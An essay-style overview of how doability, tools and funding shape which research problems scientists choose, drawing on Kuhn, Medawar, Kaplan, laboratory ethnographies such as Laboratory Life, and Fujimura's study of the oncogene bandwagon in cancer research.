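# How doability and available tools shape which research problems scientists choose

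## What makes a research problem doable

Problem choice is a researcher's or research group's decision about which question to work on next. Every science has more open questions than people to answer them. Since at least the 1960s, philosophers and sociologists of science have argued about how much the choice depends on a question's importance and how much on the means available to answer it. Working scientists discuss it less. The biologist Uri Alon remarked in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009) that scientists are expected to work out how to choose for themselves by watching their teachers. Some scientists now teach it. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), the bioengineer Michael Fischbach and the late Christopher T. Walsh developed a framework and a course on choosing problems.

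A research problem is doable for a group if the group can complete it with the tools, materials, skills, money and audience it has or can get. The sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) uses the word in this sense in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, and her list of requirements includes funds, laboratory space and people who will want the results. An audience matters because a group whose findings interest nobody will struggle to pay for its next project.

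This definition implies that a problem can be doable for one laboratory and not for another. Suppose two laboratories want to know which genes protect a green alga that survives the winter frozen into the ice of a mountain lake. The first, a genetics laboratory in a city, has a sequencing machine, live cultures of the alga, someone who can switch off single genes, and a grant on frost damage in crops. Its geneticists expect an answer in two years. The second, a field station on the lake shore, has a boat, ice drills and forty years of temperature records. Its ecologists discovered the alga and know better than anyone why the question matters, but they have no way to work on it. They could, however, find out in one season how deep in the ice the alga spends February, which the geneticists can't do because they have no drill.

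The alga is the same in both buildings, so whether a problem is doable depends on how well it fits the place where it is studied. That fit can change. If the ecologists hire a geneticist and send their samples to a sequencing company, the gene question becomes doable at the lake, though they have to pay for both.

Doability also comes in degrees. Alon measures feasibility by the expected time to finish, which depends on the researchers' skills and the laboratory's technology. He plots it against interest, meaning the knowledge a project should add. A researcher can rule out any problem that another beats on both measures. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, along which a researcher can gain interest only by giving up feasibility. The right choice among them depends on the person. A new graduate student needs an easy problem for early encouragement, while a scientist founding a laboratory,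 with ten years to fill, may want a grand challenge that splits into smaller projects. Alon warns that problems that are easy on paper are often hard in reality, so a judgment of doability can be wrong.

### Doability in AI research

In AI research, the counterparts to the boat and the sequencing machine are models and computing power. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Some developers publish the trained weights, and anyone can download, run, inspect and alter these open-weight models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. Training, running and studying models all take computing power, or compute, which in practice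 means time on specialised chips that somebody has to buy or rent.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour. A university group might want to know what changes inside a model when it gives a false answer. With a small open-weight model and a few rented chips, the group can record the model's internal calculations and compare them. If the model is closed, the group can usually see little more than the text of the answer, so the problem is doable only for the developer's staff and people they give access to.

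### Three separate claims

Discussions of this subject often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that researchers choose problems they can handle, that ideas succeed because they fit the available tools, and that this harms research by leaving better questions unanswered or better ideas undeveloped.

If thirty groups chose their topics out of curiosity, without considering equipment, and only ten happened to own machines that suited their topic, those ten would finish and publish while the other twenty stalled. A decade later the journals would contain only work that fits the machines, and a reader would naturally conclude that the scientists had chosen it for that reason, though none of them had. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for this kind of success in computing, where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software,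 not because it is better. Conversely, researchers may choose only problems they can handle, but if the rival ideas among those problems are all equally convenient to test, the tools will not explain which idea wins.

A claim of harm needs further argument, because it depends on a comparison with research that nobody completed. Somebody should have steered the twenty stalled groups towards the machines at the start if no one could have answered their questions in that decade, but doing so would have been a serious mistake if one of them was close to a great discovery. The journals do not contain enough evidence to tell which was the case.

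### Kuhn, Medawar and Kaplan

Three writers of the early 1960s supplied much of the vocabulary for these arguments, and they were not all making the same point.

In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that a paradigm gives a scientific community a criterion for choosing problems. A paradigm is an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that the community takes as the pattern for its further work. The community chooses problems that it can assume have solutions as long as nobody questions the paradigm. Kuhn called these problems puzzles, and thought that to a great extent a community admits no others as scientific. A jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes fails this criterion, because it may have no solution and so can't be used to test a player's skill. Kuhn put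 a cure for cancer and a lasting peace in the same class.

Kuhn wrote that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems because its members cannot state them in terms of "the conceptual and instrumental tools the paradigm supplies". This goes further than a shortage of equipment, since scientists cannot even consider and reject a question that they cannot formulate. Kuhn did not present this restriction as a fault. He thought that such problems could be a distraction, and that normal science seems to progress quickly because scientists stick to puzzles they should be able to solve if they are clever enough.

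For Kuhn, a problem must be more than doable to attract scientists. He noted that they regularly decline to compute further tables of planetary positions because the work repeats old procedures, even though the data may be just as significant. They want problems that surely have an answer but whose method of solution is still in doubt. The presumed solution doesn't have to be within anyone's immediate reach. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation, until in 1750 one of them found out how to apply the laws as they stood. A discipline as a whole must consider a Kuhnian puzzle soluble, which is a looser test than whether one laboratory can solve it this year.

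The best-known phrase on the subject comes from the British immunologist Peter Medawar, who compared research with politics, the art of the possible, and called it "the art of the soluble". Today in Science History traces the phrase to his review of a book by Arthur Koestler in the *New Statesman* of 19 June 1964. Good scientists, Medawar wrote, study "the most important problems they think they can solve" (quoted in Taylor, 1991, *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*). He accepted that some of the most important problems in biology were therefore not yet on the agenda of practical research. People who quote him in defence of modest projects tend to leave out his requirement that problems be important. He also said that "piffling problems" yield piffling answers (Today in Science History, *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*).

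The evolutionary biologist George Williams took a stricter view in Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), a collection of short replies from scientists and other thinkers. He held that a problem must be soluble to be scientifically important, which rules out the number of angels that can dance on a pinhead. This definition dismisses the worry about harm without examining any cases, because it means that no science can ever neglect an important problem for being insoluble. The angels are also an unusual example, because nobody will ever count them, whereas most of the problems that a laboratory passes over are out of reach only for that laboratory, or only for now.

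The philosopher Abraham Kaplan was the most troubled of the three. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences, he described his law of the instrument, by which a small boy with a new hammer will find that everything needs pounding. In a passage that the organisational theorist Karl Weick quotes, Kaplan says that scientists similarly formulate problems so that solving them requires the very techniques they are good at. Unlike someone who picks an easy problem over a hard one, a researcher who does this may take up a hard and important question and restate it, perhaps without noticing, until a familiar technique will answer it.

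Kaplan's other image is the drunkard's search. A drunk man hunts for his house key under a street lamp, although he dropped it some distance away, because the light is better there. Kaplan believed that this habit of searching where it is easy to look, rather than where the answer is likely to be, spoiled much of the effort in behavioural science. It is now usually called the streetlight effect. The story was already an old joke. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square.

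The drunkard who looks for his key under the lamppost is foolish because he knows he dropped it elsewhere, but researchers seldom know where the answer is. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a post on the blog The Universe of Disco, distinguishes the two situations and argues that the lamp is a good place to start for someone who doesn't know where the thing is, provided they are prepared to search in the dark later.

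Searching under the lamp first can make sense even when the key is probably elsewhere. Suppose the lit patch takes 5 minutes to search and the dark street takes 60, a search of the right place always finds the key, and there is a one in four chance that the key is in the light. Starting under the lamp then takes at most 5 + ¾ × 60 = 50 minutes on average, while starting in the dark takes 60 + ¼ × 5, or a little over 61. With these search times, the lamp is the better place to start as long as the chance that the key is there is above one in thirteen. So a critic who accuses a field of the streetlight effect has to give some reason to think that the answer lies elsewhere, or some sign that the researchers will never look beyond the easy places.

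### Why doability is hard to isolate

Tractable problems are often fashionable, funded and publishable as well. Alon describes scientists who choose problems that will get them into valued journals, and from there into a job and tenure. Alon also describes a "loud voice" of colleagues' interests that competes with a researcher's own. A tumour virologist in one of the cancer laboratories Fujimura studied told her that funders would not support anyone who warned them to expect no progress in five years. If funders behave this way, quick problems are easier to fund as well as to finish, and a field where many people are finishing projects soon attracts more researchers. According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were taking up the study of cancer genes primarily because so many others had.

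Money and an audience help make a problem doable, so a researcher who chooses a problem for its funding is in one sense choosing doable work. The definition can also be circular. If a problem counts as doable because somebody did it, then researchers do doable problems by definition. The claim that they choose doable problems could turn out false only if one can establish what a group was able to do before looking at what it did. Alon has the impression that many current projects are both difficult and of low interest, partly because scientists take difficulty for a sign of quality. The cleanest test would be a case in which a tool suddenly became cheaper while fashion and funding stayed the same.

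Each kind of evidence covers part of this question. Historians can follow an idea for decades and see whether it took off when a suitable machine arrived, but they can study only one course of events, and ideas that never got a suitable machine leave few records. Experiments, and policy changes that work like them, come closest to showing cause because they give a tool to some researchers and not others, but the results apply only to that tool and those researchers. Publication counts cover thousands of scientists but omit unfinished work, so it is hard to tell whether scientists chose some problems more often or only finished them more often. To conclude from any of this evidence that harm was done, one must also judge what the same researchers could have found instead.

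Surveys can identify projects that researchers turned down and their reasons, as far as the researchers know them. Medawar doubted that kind of self-knowledge. He wrote that a scientist who is asked what the scientific method is will look solemn and shifty-eyed, having no opinion to declare. An observer who spends months in a laboratory depends less on such answers and can watch a group drop one question for another while the reasons are still fresh, but one person has time to observe only a few laboratories.

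## What observers saw in working laboratories

In the late 1970s a few sociologists and philosophers began spending months at a time in laboratories to watch scientists work, using a method from anthropology called ethnography. One of the first was the sociologist Karin Knorr, who later published as Knorr-Cetina. From October 1976 to October 1977 she followed a group that studied plant proteins at a government-financed institute in Berkeley, California. She also interviewed people from other groups at the institute, which employed more than 300 scientists.

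### Starting from the solution

Knorr came to think that scientists often start with an asset, or a solution they have noticed, and then find a problem for it. In textbooks, a scientist usually starts with a hypothesis, works out how to test it and then looks for the equipment. She called one of her first papers on the Berkeley work *Tinkering toward success* (1979), and a tinkerer tends to start with the parts on the bench and look for something to make of them. If an institute buys a rare new microscope, anyone who gets time on it still has to find something worth looking at, and will naturally prefer things that ordinary microscopes can't show.

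Sociologists of science use the word "opportunism", without meaning it as criticism, to describe how scientists shape their research around what is locally available. Scientists can often borrow, buy or build what they lack, so they are not limited to what they already have.

Knorr's account differs from Medawar's picture of a scientist who surveys the important problems and picks one that looks soluble. If Medawar's scientist loses access to a microscope, he can still say years later which question he would have liked to answer with it. If Knorr is right, the scientist may never have had a list of problems to choose from, and without the microscope nobody would ask the question. A survey of abandoned projects would therefore not find it.

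In *The Scientist as an Analogical Reasoner*, Knorr describes a conversation over a packed lunch. A scientist had exposed proteins to different temperatures and could not explain the volumes he had obtained. A colleague suggested that the hardness of the protein particles might matter. The scientist turned the worst-looking sample in his hands and said that it "looks just like sand". If so, he reasoned, heat must have denatured the protein, meaning that its molecules had lost their natural shape. Most people in his field believed that denatured protein merely diluted whatever they added it to. Sand could only dilute, so if the protein behaved like sand, the dilution theory was right. If it didn't, he could finally discard a theory he disliked and propose his own.

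Within three hours he had dropped his other work, found some chemically pure sand in the storage room and run a rough comparison, badly scratching and almost ruining a blender. The sand behaved quite differently from the protein. This preliminary result eventually led to a new theory of protein additives and a detailed investigation of how protein particles behave.

Because the sand was in stock, the scientist could run the test in an afternoon without ordering anything. But he already had a puzzle and wanted to refute the dilution theory before he thought of sand. The contents of the storage room affected how and when he tested that theory. It is less clear that they affected which theory he tested, so the episode only partly supports Knorr's claim.

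Handling materials can also raise new questions. In *Social and Scientific Method*, Knorr-Cetina describes a scientist who picked up six protein samples before measuring them. He had treated them all by the same standard method, yet they felt different, so he began to suspect the method, which by his account had been used almost universally for at least thirty years. He varied it until the samples felt alike, and disputed the old method in a separate paper. Six months earlier, he had done the same kind of experiment with a student's help, in the same laboratory and with the same technique. He never looked at the samples that time, and he could make no sense of the student's data. The problem occurred to him only when he handled the samples himself.

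Knorr also asked scientists at the institute how their most innovative work had begun. They regularly said they had noticed a similarity between two problems and applied something from one to the other. One biochemist knew how to isolate steroid hormones from urine. A biologist colleague was interested in a slime mould whose separate, amoeba-like cells gather and turn into an ordinary-looking mould when one of them releases a substance that attracts the others. Nobody knew what the substance was. The biologist, who was pregnant, tried some of her own urine on the mould because it contained steroids, and thought it worked, though nobody could repeat the result. Neither the hormones the biochemist isolated from her urine nor the pure hormones he kept in the laboratory had any effect. He then separated the mould's own contents into fractions, using methods he had developed over the years, and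 tested each fraction until one made the cells gather. He said the active substance was a steroid, though of a different class from the hormones of pregnancy.

He had his methods before he had the problem. The problem was not trivial, since many biologists valued the mould as a model of how cells change from one type to another. But Knorr had asked for stories of innovation, so she heard about methods that had been transferred successfully. A biochemist who had tried a method on other organisms and learned nothing would have had no reason to mention it.

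### The search for a brain hormone

In October 1975 the French philosopher Bruno Latour began nearly two years of observation in the physiologist Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. *Laboratory Life* (1979), which Latour wrote with the sociologist Steve Woolgar, explains how the laboratory had come to study a substance called TRF.

TRF comes from the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, and makes the pituitary gland release a hormone called TSH. In 1962 most specialists agreed that the hypothalamus controlled the pituitary through substances like TRF, but nobody had worked out the chemical structure of any of them. Guillemin decided to find the structure of one, and at first it did not matter much which. His group had failed for years with one candidate and become interested in another. Then a technician who had worked on TSH joined the laboratory,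 and Guillemin decided to set up a new assay, a test that detects a substance by its biological effect. The assay was a sideline, but it worked fairly well within six months, and Guillemin recalled that it then became obvious they could study TRF.

Guillemin therefore picked TRF partly because of who had just arrived. His larger decision, to obtain a structure at all, did not depend on what was already available. TRF occurs in such small quantities that the work needed millions of hypothalami, and nobody had processed brain tissue on that scale. Andrew Schally, who led a rival group, said that they had to create a whole technology and that collecting a million fragments took a year of 60-hour weeks. In 1965 Guillemin's group reported that the supply of brain tissue was still the main obstacle. Some thought he should have waited until chemists could analyse far smaller amounts at a much lower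 cost. He and Schally set the goal first and then built the means to reach it, the reverse of what Knorr described. The work took them until 1969 and was paid for by American funding agencies.

One of Guillemin's assumptions came from the available tools. He assumed that the unknown substance, TRF, was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, because existing chemistry was useful in this field only if it was. He didn't know whether he was right, but TRF turned out to consist of three linked amino acids. If it had been something else, the assumption could have wasted eight years of his work.

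The project also changed what other groups could do. In 1963 Guillemin published fourteen conditions that a substance should meet before being accepted as a new releasing factor. Meeting them took expensive equipment and a team with several specialities. A chemist who worked for Geoffrey Harris, a founder of the field, gave up because he saw no way to match American money and scale from England. In Prague, a researcher named Schreiber had to collect hypothalami himself, then realised that he needed 20,000, not 200. A colleague of his remembered waiting half a year for radioactive iodine from England, and said that it made no sense to spend time on a field in which one could not compete. Their rivals had raised the standard of proof, and results that would once have been accepted no longer were. A problem can therefore stop being doable for a group even if its own laboratory has not changed.

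A problem can also become doable because other people have solved an earlier one. Between 1962 and 1970, fewer than 25 people published papers on isolating TRF. Once they had its structure, chemical companies could sell it, and a much larger group of researchers, most of them from neighbouring disciplines, began to use it in their own experiments, for instance on the body temperature of rats. They no longer needed a million brain fragments to start. Of the cases in these studies, this is the closest to a tool suddenly getting cheaper, though the discovery must also have made TRF more fashionable.

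Latour saw none of these decisions being made. He and Woolgar reconstructed them from citation records and from interviews in the mid-1970s, when the people involved were recalling events from more than ten years earlier and did not always agree. Schreiber's colleague also blamed the hostility to endocrinology in communist Czechoslovakia, but Guillemin dismissed that as a rationalisation and thought Schreiber had simply missed his chance. The evidence for the most consequential choice of problem in *Laboratory Life* is therefore scientists' memories, which direct observation was supposed to make unnecessary.

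### What recurred in six studies

In *New developments in science studies*, Knorr-Cetina compared six of these projects and named each after a place. Latour and Woolgar conducted the La Jolla study, and she conducted the Berkeley study herself. In Irvine, California, Michael Lynch observed another brain science laboratory. John Law and Rob Williams, from Keele in England, studied two cell biology laboratories, one British and one German. In Troy, New York, Michael Zenzen and Sal Restivo watched chemists who worked on liquids that do not mix. The Burnaby study, by D. McKegney in Canada, followed ecologists interested in mammal reproduction.

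Observers repeatedly found that what scientists did depended on local circumstances. These included which apparatus worked, which chemicals and utensils were in stock, what the library held, whether a trained technician or a colleague with the right know-how was around, and which routine analyses service laboratories would run. Events outside the building mattered too, such as a drought, an energy crisis or that year's policy at the US Food and Drug Administration. Knorr-Cetina reports that Zenzen and Restivo put particular weight on people, whose individual quirks and commitments accounted for some of the accidents of research. The two regarded such accidents as part of research rather than interruptions to it.

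In *Social and Scientific Method*, Knorr-Cetina notes that Lynch, and Zenzen and Restivo, had independently reached findings similar to hers, which makes it less likely that she saw only what she was looking for. Still, five of the six studies were in the life sciences and the sixth was in chemistry. None covered mathematicians, whose work depends much less on the materials on hand.

Most of what these observers recorded was also on a smaller scale than problem choice. A scientist choosing between a filter and a centrifuge may ask which is quicker, which uses less energy or which is available. Small choices like this can together lead to a new research problem, as they did after the test with the sand, but an observer could watch a hundred of them without seeing anyone choose a research question.

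Observations in working laboratories show that scientists judge feasibility less consistently than Alon's plot of interest against feasibility would suggest. Knorr-Cetina mentions scientists who started research because it promised to save energy costs, but who were never bothered by the cost of the chemicals they used. "Cost" could mean labour, time, electricity or the health risk of a toxic chemical, depending on the step they had reached. It is hard to compare the feasibility of two projects if scientists keep changing the criteria they use to judge it.

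Funding agencies also helped define the problems scientists worked on. The grant proposals that Knorr-Cetina examined went through many stages of rewriting, in which the scientists and the agency negotiated what the problem was. By the time a project reached the bench, its definition already reflected what the agency would pay for. An observer who saw only the bench could easily attribute the choice of problem to the equipment and miss the funder's part in it.

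Scientists could also overcome local limits, so the equipment a laboratory had at the start of a project did not show everything it could study. They brought in papers and know-how that were unfamiliar in their own laboratory, and they altered the things they studied until they could work on them. In a later essay, *The Couch, the Cathedral, and the Laboratory*, Knorr Cetina points out that laboratory scientists rarely have to take a natural object as it is, where it is or when it happens. They can purify it, carry it indoors and make an event occur as often as they need. Even astronomers, who once had to wait for the right weather and season, can now collect electronic images of a comet and analyse them at their desks.

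Knorr-Cetina did not think an observer could predict what scientists would choose from knowing one of these circumstances or the people involved. She wrote that choices in the laboratory "cannot be read off from the scientists' contextual involvements". The same circumstance matters in one situation and not in the next, and scientists reach many decisions through conversations that can have different outcomes.

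Explaining a scientist's choice afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If the scientist uses a new microscope, an observer can cite the microscope as the reason, and if he ignores it, the observer can usually cite a missing technician or a grant condition. Because observers could have explained either outcome this way, such explanations are weak evidence that tools determine which problems scientists choose.

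Knorr-Cetina's warning concerns single decisions, however, and a tendency can be strong even if no single case is predictable. She allowed for such tendencies when she asked whether ethnographers would find recurring patterns if they compared different laboratories. Researchers have since used statistics to predict which genes biologists study.

### Ethnographies of computing

Samir Passi and Solon Barocas later found something similar during six months of ethnographic fieldwork with a company's data science team, described in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The team had to turn broad business goals into problems it could tackle with data, which meant finding something measurable to stand in for what the business wanted. The problem remained open to negotiation as the work went on. Kaplan had worried about this kind of restatement, but the team could not have begun without it.

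Florian Jaton observed a computer science laboratory that worked on digital images. In *We Get the Algorithms of Our Ground Truths* (2017), he argued that an algorithm depends on its "ground truth", a set of examples for which people have supplied the correct answers. Researchers use those examples to design and judge the algorithm, so whoever assembles them also defines the problem the algorithm solves. Unlike a centrifuge, which biologists can use to study many different questions, a set of labelled images is built around one question, and other groups that adopt the set for convenience adopt that question too.

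Neither study directly tests Knorr's claim. The company team started from a business goal, not an asset, and Jaton was mainly concerned with how people make algorithms.

### The observations and the philosophy

Many of the laboratory ethnographers were constructivists. Knorr-Cetina held that scientists are better thought of as constructing the world than as depicting it. Latour and Woolgar wrote that TRF was at first only a repeatable difference between two curves, and they avoided saying that anyone had discovered it. They added that TRF was still just as solid a fact.

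The observations don't depend on this philosophy. Guillemin turned to TRF after the technician arrived, whether TRF had been in animals' brains all along or came into being with the assay. Someone who believes that scientists discover a world that already exists can accept all of Knorr's cases and conclude that convenience affects which parts of it they discover first. Such a person can also explain simply why scientists care so much about workable materials. Materials can obstruct the work whatever anyone thinks about them, as the sand did when it scratched the blender. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, took a similar position in his introduction to *Laboratory Life*. He doubted Latour and Woolgar's way of thinking but wanted more people to examine scientists at work as directly as they had.

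One of the theoretical claims bears on whether opportunism harms research. Knorr-Cetina suggested that local accidents help science to change, much as chance variation helps species to evolve. If each laboratory chooses problems to suit its own odd mix of instruments and skills, laboratories may together try more things than they would under any central plan. This is plausible, but it is an analogy, and none of the six studies, as she describes them, compared the discoveries of opportunistic laboratories with those of laboratories that chose their problems in some other way. The analogy would fail if every laboratory had the same instruments, because they would tend to have the same accidents.

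### What an observer can see

Scientific papers make research look more orderly than it was, and an observer in the laboratory can correct that impression. A reader of a paper on protein additives would probably assume the comparison with sand was planned. Only someone who was at lunch with the scientist would know that a remark there about a bad sample led to the comparison, and that he dropped his other work to do it.

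But that was one lunch in one building, and Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, asks what justifies generalising from a single laboratory. Whatever happens in one laboratory happens somewhere in science, but it may not happen in science generally. Similarly, people on Earth are in space and feel Earth's gravity, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people feel the same gravity throughout space.

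Observers did not pick their sites to be typical, either. Havstad quotes Knorr-Cetina's study of opportunism, *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981), in which she explained that she chose the laboratory because it would accept her and the group because one of its scientists was willing to be her informant. She reminded readers that she had watched "a handful of scientists in one problem area at one research laboratory".

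Havstad repeated Latour's study to see how widely its results applied. More than three decades after Latour left the Salk Institute, Havstad observed a gene expression laboratory there almost every week for about two years and carried out 21 interviews. The analysis in *Laboratory Life* fitted this second laboratory surprisingly well. That is reassuring, but both laboratories were prestigious and belonged to the same institute. Havstad was also testing broad ideas about scientific work, such as how a conjecture becomes an accepted fact, which could hold in both places even if the two groups chose their problems differently.

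The problems that nobody took up are the hardest for observers to see. They can notice when a group drops a question, as Harris's chemist did. But to notice a question that never came up, they would need to know enough science to think of it themselves, and Salk described Latour and Woolgar as laymen in laboratory science. An ethnographer at the field station on the mountain lake would have filled several notebooks with observations about ice drills and temperature records, but would have written nothing about genes unless one of the ecologists happened to mention wanting to know which ones protect the alga.

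## How a problem is made doable: Fujimura's study of cancer research

Knorr and Latour mainly described scientists using what they had or could easily get. In the 1980s Joan Fujimura studied how scientists brought together everything else they needed. She looked at American cancer research, which was then moving quickly towards the study of genes.

In *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Fujimura argued that a problem is doable when scientists can make their tasks fit together at three levels: the experiment, the laboratory and the social world. The experiment is the work at the bench. The laboratory is the group, with its staff, equipment, budget and other projects. The social world is everyone outside the laboratory whose money, permission or interest the project needs, such as funding agencies, regulators, companies and other scientists in the field. Fujimura called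 the fit between these levels "alignment".

Matching the levels takes planning and coordination, which sociologists call articulation work. For the ecologists at the mountain lake, it would mean finding the geneticist, the sequencing company and funding for both. This work is separate from studying the algae, and little of it would appear in their published paper. The sociologist Anselm Strauss, whose work Fujimura drew on, noted that people on a project may not think much about how they get it done. Strauss (1988) also stressed timing, since the parts of a project have to fit together when they are needed.

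### When the levels don't match

Fujimura illustrated her framework with a biotechnology company's research on cancer-related antibodies. Antibodies are immune system proteins that bind to particular targets. Biologists use them to find proteins in cells, and doctors use them as drugs. The wider history of antibodies includes mismatches at all three levels.

Even a group with trained staff and a generous grant can have an experiment fail because its antibody binds to the wrong protein. According to *Optimizing Production of Antigens and Fabs in the Context of Generating Recombinant Antibodies to Human Proteins* (2015), suppliers offered more than 500,000 antibodies, but only about a third recognised their targets specifically.

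In other cases the experiment works but the laboratory lacks the experience and equipment for it. In 1975 researchers reported a way to make monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies produced by a single line of cells. Several groups soon had promising results in treating patients, but drug companies showed little interest at first. *Assessment of the Evolution of Cancer Treatment Therapies* explains that many of these companies knew how to synthesise small molecules chemically but had no experience with large ones produced by living cells. They would have needed sophisticated new equipment and strict control over cell growth.

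The companies also doubted that antibodies would make enough profit, and most clinicians preferred to test combinations of drugs they already knew. Buying equipment would not have fixed this mismatch with the social world. The companies took years to change their view, and did so partly because researchers had engineered better antibodies.

Greg Winter, one of those researchers, came to antibodies because of his laboratory's needs. In the mid-1980s the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge was considering him for a permanent post. He could have applied his methods for redesigning proteins to enzymes, but according to *Building for the future*, the head of his division, Fred Sanger, suggested that he would fit in better if he worked on antibodies. Winter then "humanized" monoclonal antibodies, making them more like human ones and so more useful as drugs.

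Scientists can sometimes fix a mismatch at one level by changing another. In 1976 Herbert Boyer, a co-founder of Genentech, wanted to clone the human insulin gene (copy it in bacteria). US guidelines required a high-security laboratory for work with natural human DNA, and Boyer was reluctant to use one. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how he changed the experiment instead, arranging for two specialists in California to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover.

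The same experimental result can also satisfy one social world and not another. As Fujimura put it, "technology alone cannot make problems doable". *Situated efficacy*, a history of vaccines against foot-and-mouth disease, applies her three levels to France and Britain between the 1930s and the 1960s. Both countries prepared the vaccines by the same methods, and the vaccines were about equally effective in experiments. But British experts rejected them all, including the British ones, because nobody could show statistically that any of them worked every time. French experts came to the opposite conclusion.

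Articulation work is easier when a project is modular, meaning that people can do one part of it without keeping track of the rest. A cancer researcher described such a project to Fujimura at the end of 1983. His group would identify a protein involved in turning normal cells cancerous, clone the gene for it, and sequence the gene, which means determining the order of its chemical bases. These procedures were familiar by then, and he said anyone could see what should come next. He added that sequencing might not solve the cancer problem, "but it will give some information".

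### The oncogene package

Fujimura's 1988 study explains how this kind of project became so common. She collected her material through 1986 by interviewing scientists, technicians, students, administrators and the managers of a biotechnology company, observing university and company laboratories, and taking part in courses on tumour biology. She also read journal articles, laboratory manuals and suppliers' catalogues. The catalogues are useful evidence of what a laboratory could buy because they don't depend on scientists' memories.

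Cancer is a name for more than a hundred diseases that involve uncontrolled cell growth. Until the mid-1970s, researchers studied it through chemicals, hormones, radiation, viruses and inbred mice, among other things. Molecular biologists played little part because they had worked mainly on bacteria and other simple organisms and could not manipulate animal DNA. That changed with recombinant DNA technology, a set of methods for cutting DNA out of one organism, joining it to the DNA of another and copying the result in bacteria. In 1973 biologists first combined DNA from a bacterium and a more complex organism. By 1977 they had better techniques for cloning and sequencing, but only specialists could use them efficiently.

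Two groups applied the new methods to cancer. Tumour virologists, who study viruses that cause tumours in animals, said they had found genes in normal cells that could turn a cell cancerous. Molecular biologists who moved DNA from human tumours into other cells reported finding the same class of genes. Together, the two groups promoted the oncogene theory, which holds that cancer starts when certain normal genes change into cancer genes, or oncogenes.

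Fujimura called the combination of this theory and the recombinant DNA methods a "standardized package". Laboratories could adopt it fairly easily because they could use the theory to choose which gene to study and to interpret the results, and the methods to carry out the steps in between. Many people, laboratories and organisations then committed their resources to the same approach, a development she called a "bandwagon".

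### How the cost of entry fell

Laboratories rarely have much money to spare for a change of direction. Their budgets usually change in small steps, and a new line of research can require new staff, skills and instruments. Fujimura therefore paid close attention to how much it cost to start a new line.

One early obstacle was separating pieces of DNA by size. Biologists used a centrifuge, which spins samples at high speed, but it took someone with "golden hands" to get a good result, so few researchers tried. Then suppliers began to sell equipment for electrophoresis, in which an electric current pulls DNA through a gel and the shorter pieces travel further. Researchers with ordinary skill could now follow a standard procedure, and experiments that needed the technique became common.

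Sequencing became easier to learn too. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a sequencing method, tested the method by giving a gene to a student who had never sequenced DNA. The student correctly sequenced about 1,000 letters in seven months, then completed his thesis by sequencing the rest of the DNA molecule that carried the gene in another six months. By 1986 automated machines could do work that had once been enough for a thesis, and their operators mainly needed to know which chemicals to put in.

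In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, published *Molecular Cloning*, a manual of step-by-step recipes. Scientists could order the enzymes that cut DNA from companies such as New England Biolabs instead of purifying their own. The first automatic machine for making short pieces of DNA went on sale in 1981, and seven more reliable ones had followed by 1984. Researchers outside the few elite institutions that developed the methods could get nearly everything they needed by post.

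Some of what they ordered came from the theory's supporters. A probe is a piece of DNA used to find a matching gene, and one laboratory had so many requests for its two oncogene probes that a technician worked full-time on making and sending them out. The laboratory eventually gave its stocks to the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit repository in Maryland, which charged only for maintenance and shipping. The probes were cheap and convenient, but they had been designed around particular hypotheses about cancer, so a laboratory that ordered one also took on part of a research question. When every laboratory orders from the same catalogues, there is less room for the local accidents that Knorr-Cetina valued.

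Scientists can also use ready-made materials without understanding how they were made, which is why Fujimura described standardized tools as black boxes. This is a risk if something is wrong with the materials, as with the unreliable antibodies. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures* (2026) suggests that manufacturers have little incentive to check their antibodies properly as long as researchers choose them by supplier reputation and previous use.

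### Why other laboratories joined

The supporters of the oncogene theory also supplied questions, without which a hormone specialist would not have known what to do with the methods. Fujimura identified three conditions that these questions met: scientists could investigate the questions with recombinant DNA and other molecular methods, laboratories already had the necessary resources or could bring them in fairly easily, and the answers would satisfy important audiences. These conditions correspond closely to the experiment, the laboratory and the social world, so much of the articulation work was done before a new group started.

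J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's leading figures, listed many such questions in a 1983 review article. He connected oncogenes with evolution, normal growth, inherited disease and the effects of chemicals, so that specialists in each could see a place for their own work. Supporters also gave talks to biologists in other fields. One person who attended a cell biology conference told Fujimura that such a talk awed most of the audience, who could not judge the difficulties in the data.

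Fujimura did not think researchers would abandon a successful programme just because a new one was available. They changed course when the opportunities outweighed the costs, or when they could find no way around an obstacle. She gave four reasons for adopting the package:

- It offered a chance to work on human cancer.
- It opened up unexplored and exciting territory.
- Laboratories could acquire fashionable new methods at a reasonable starting cost.
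- Some laboratories had reached a dead end, and critics had called the work at some cancer institutes old-fashioned.

Tumour virologists needed a new direction most urgently. Since 1964 the National Cancer Institute, the main US government funder of cancer research, had run a programme based on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. Researchers found viral genes that caused tumours in laboratory animals, but could not trace naturally occurring human tumours to them. A review committee severely criticised the programme in 1974, and the institute broke it up in 1980. Virologists who moved to studying oncogenes in normal human cells could keep using much of their expertise and give funders the link to human cancer that the funders wanted.

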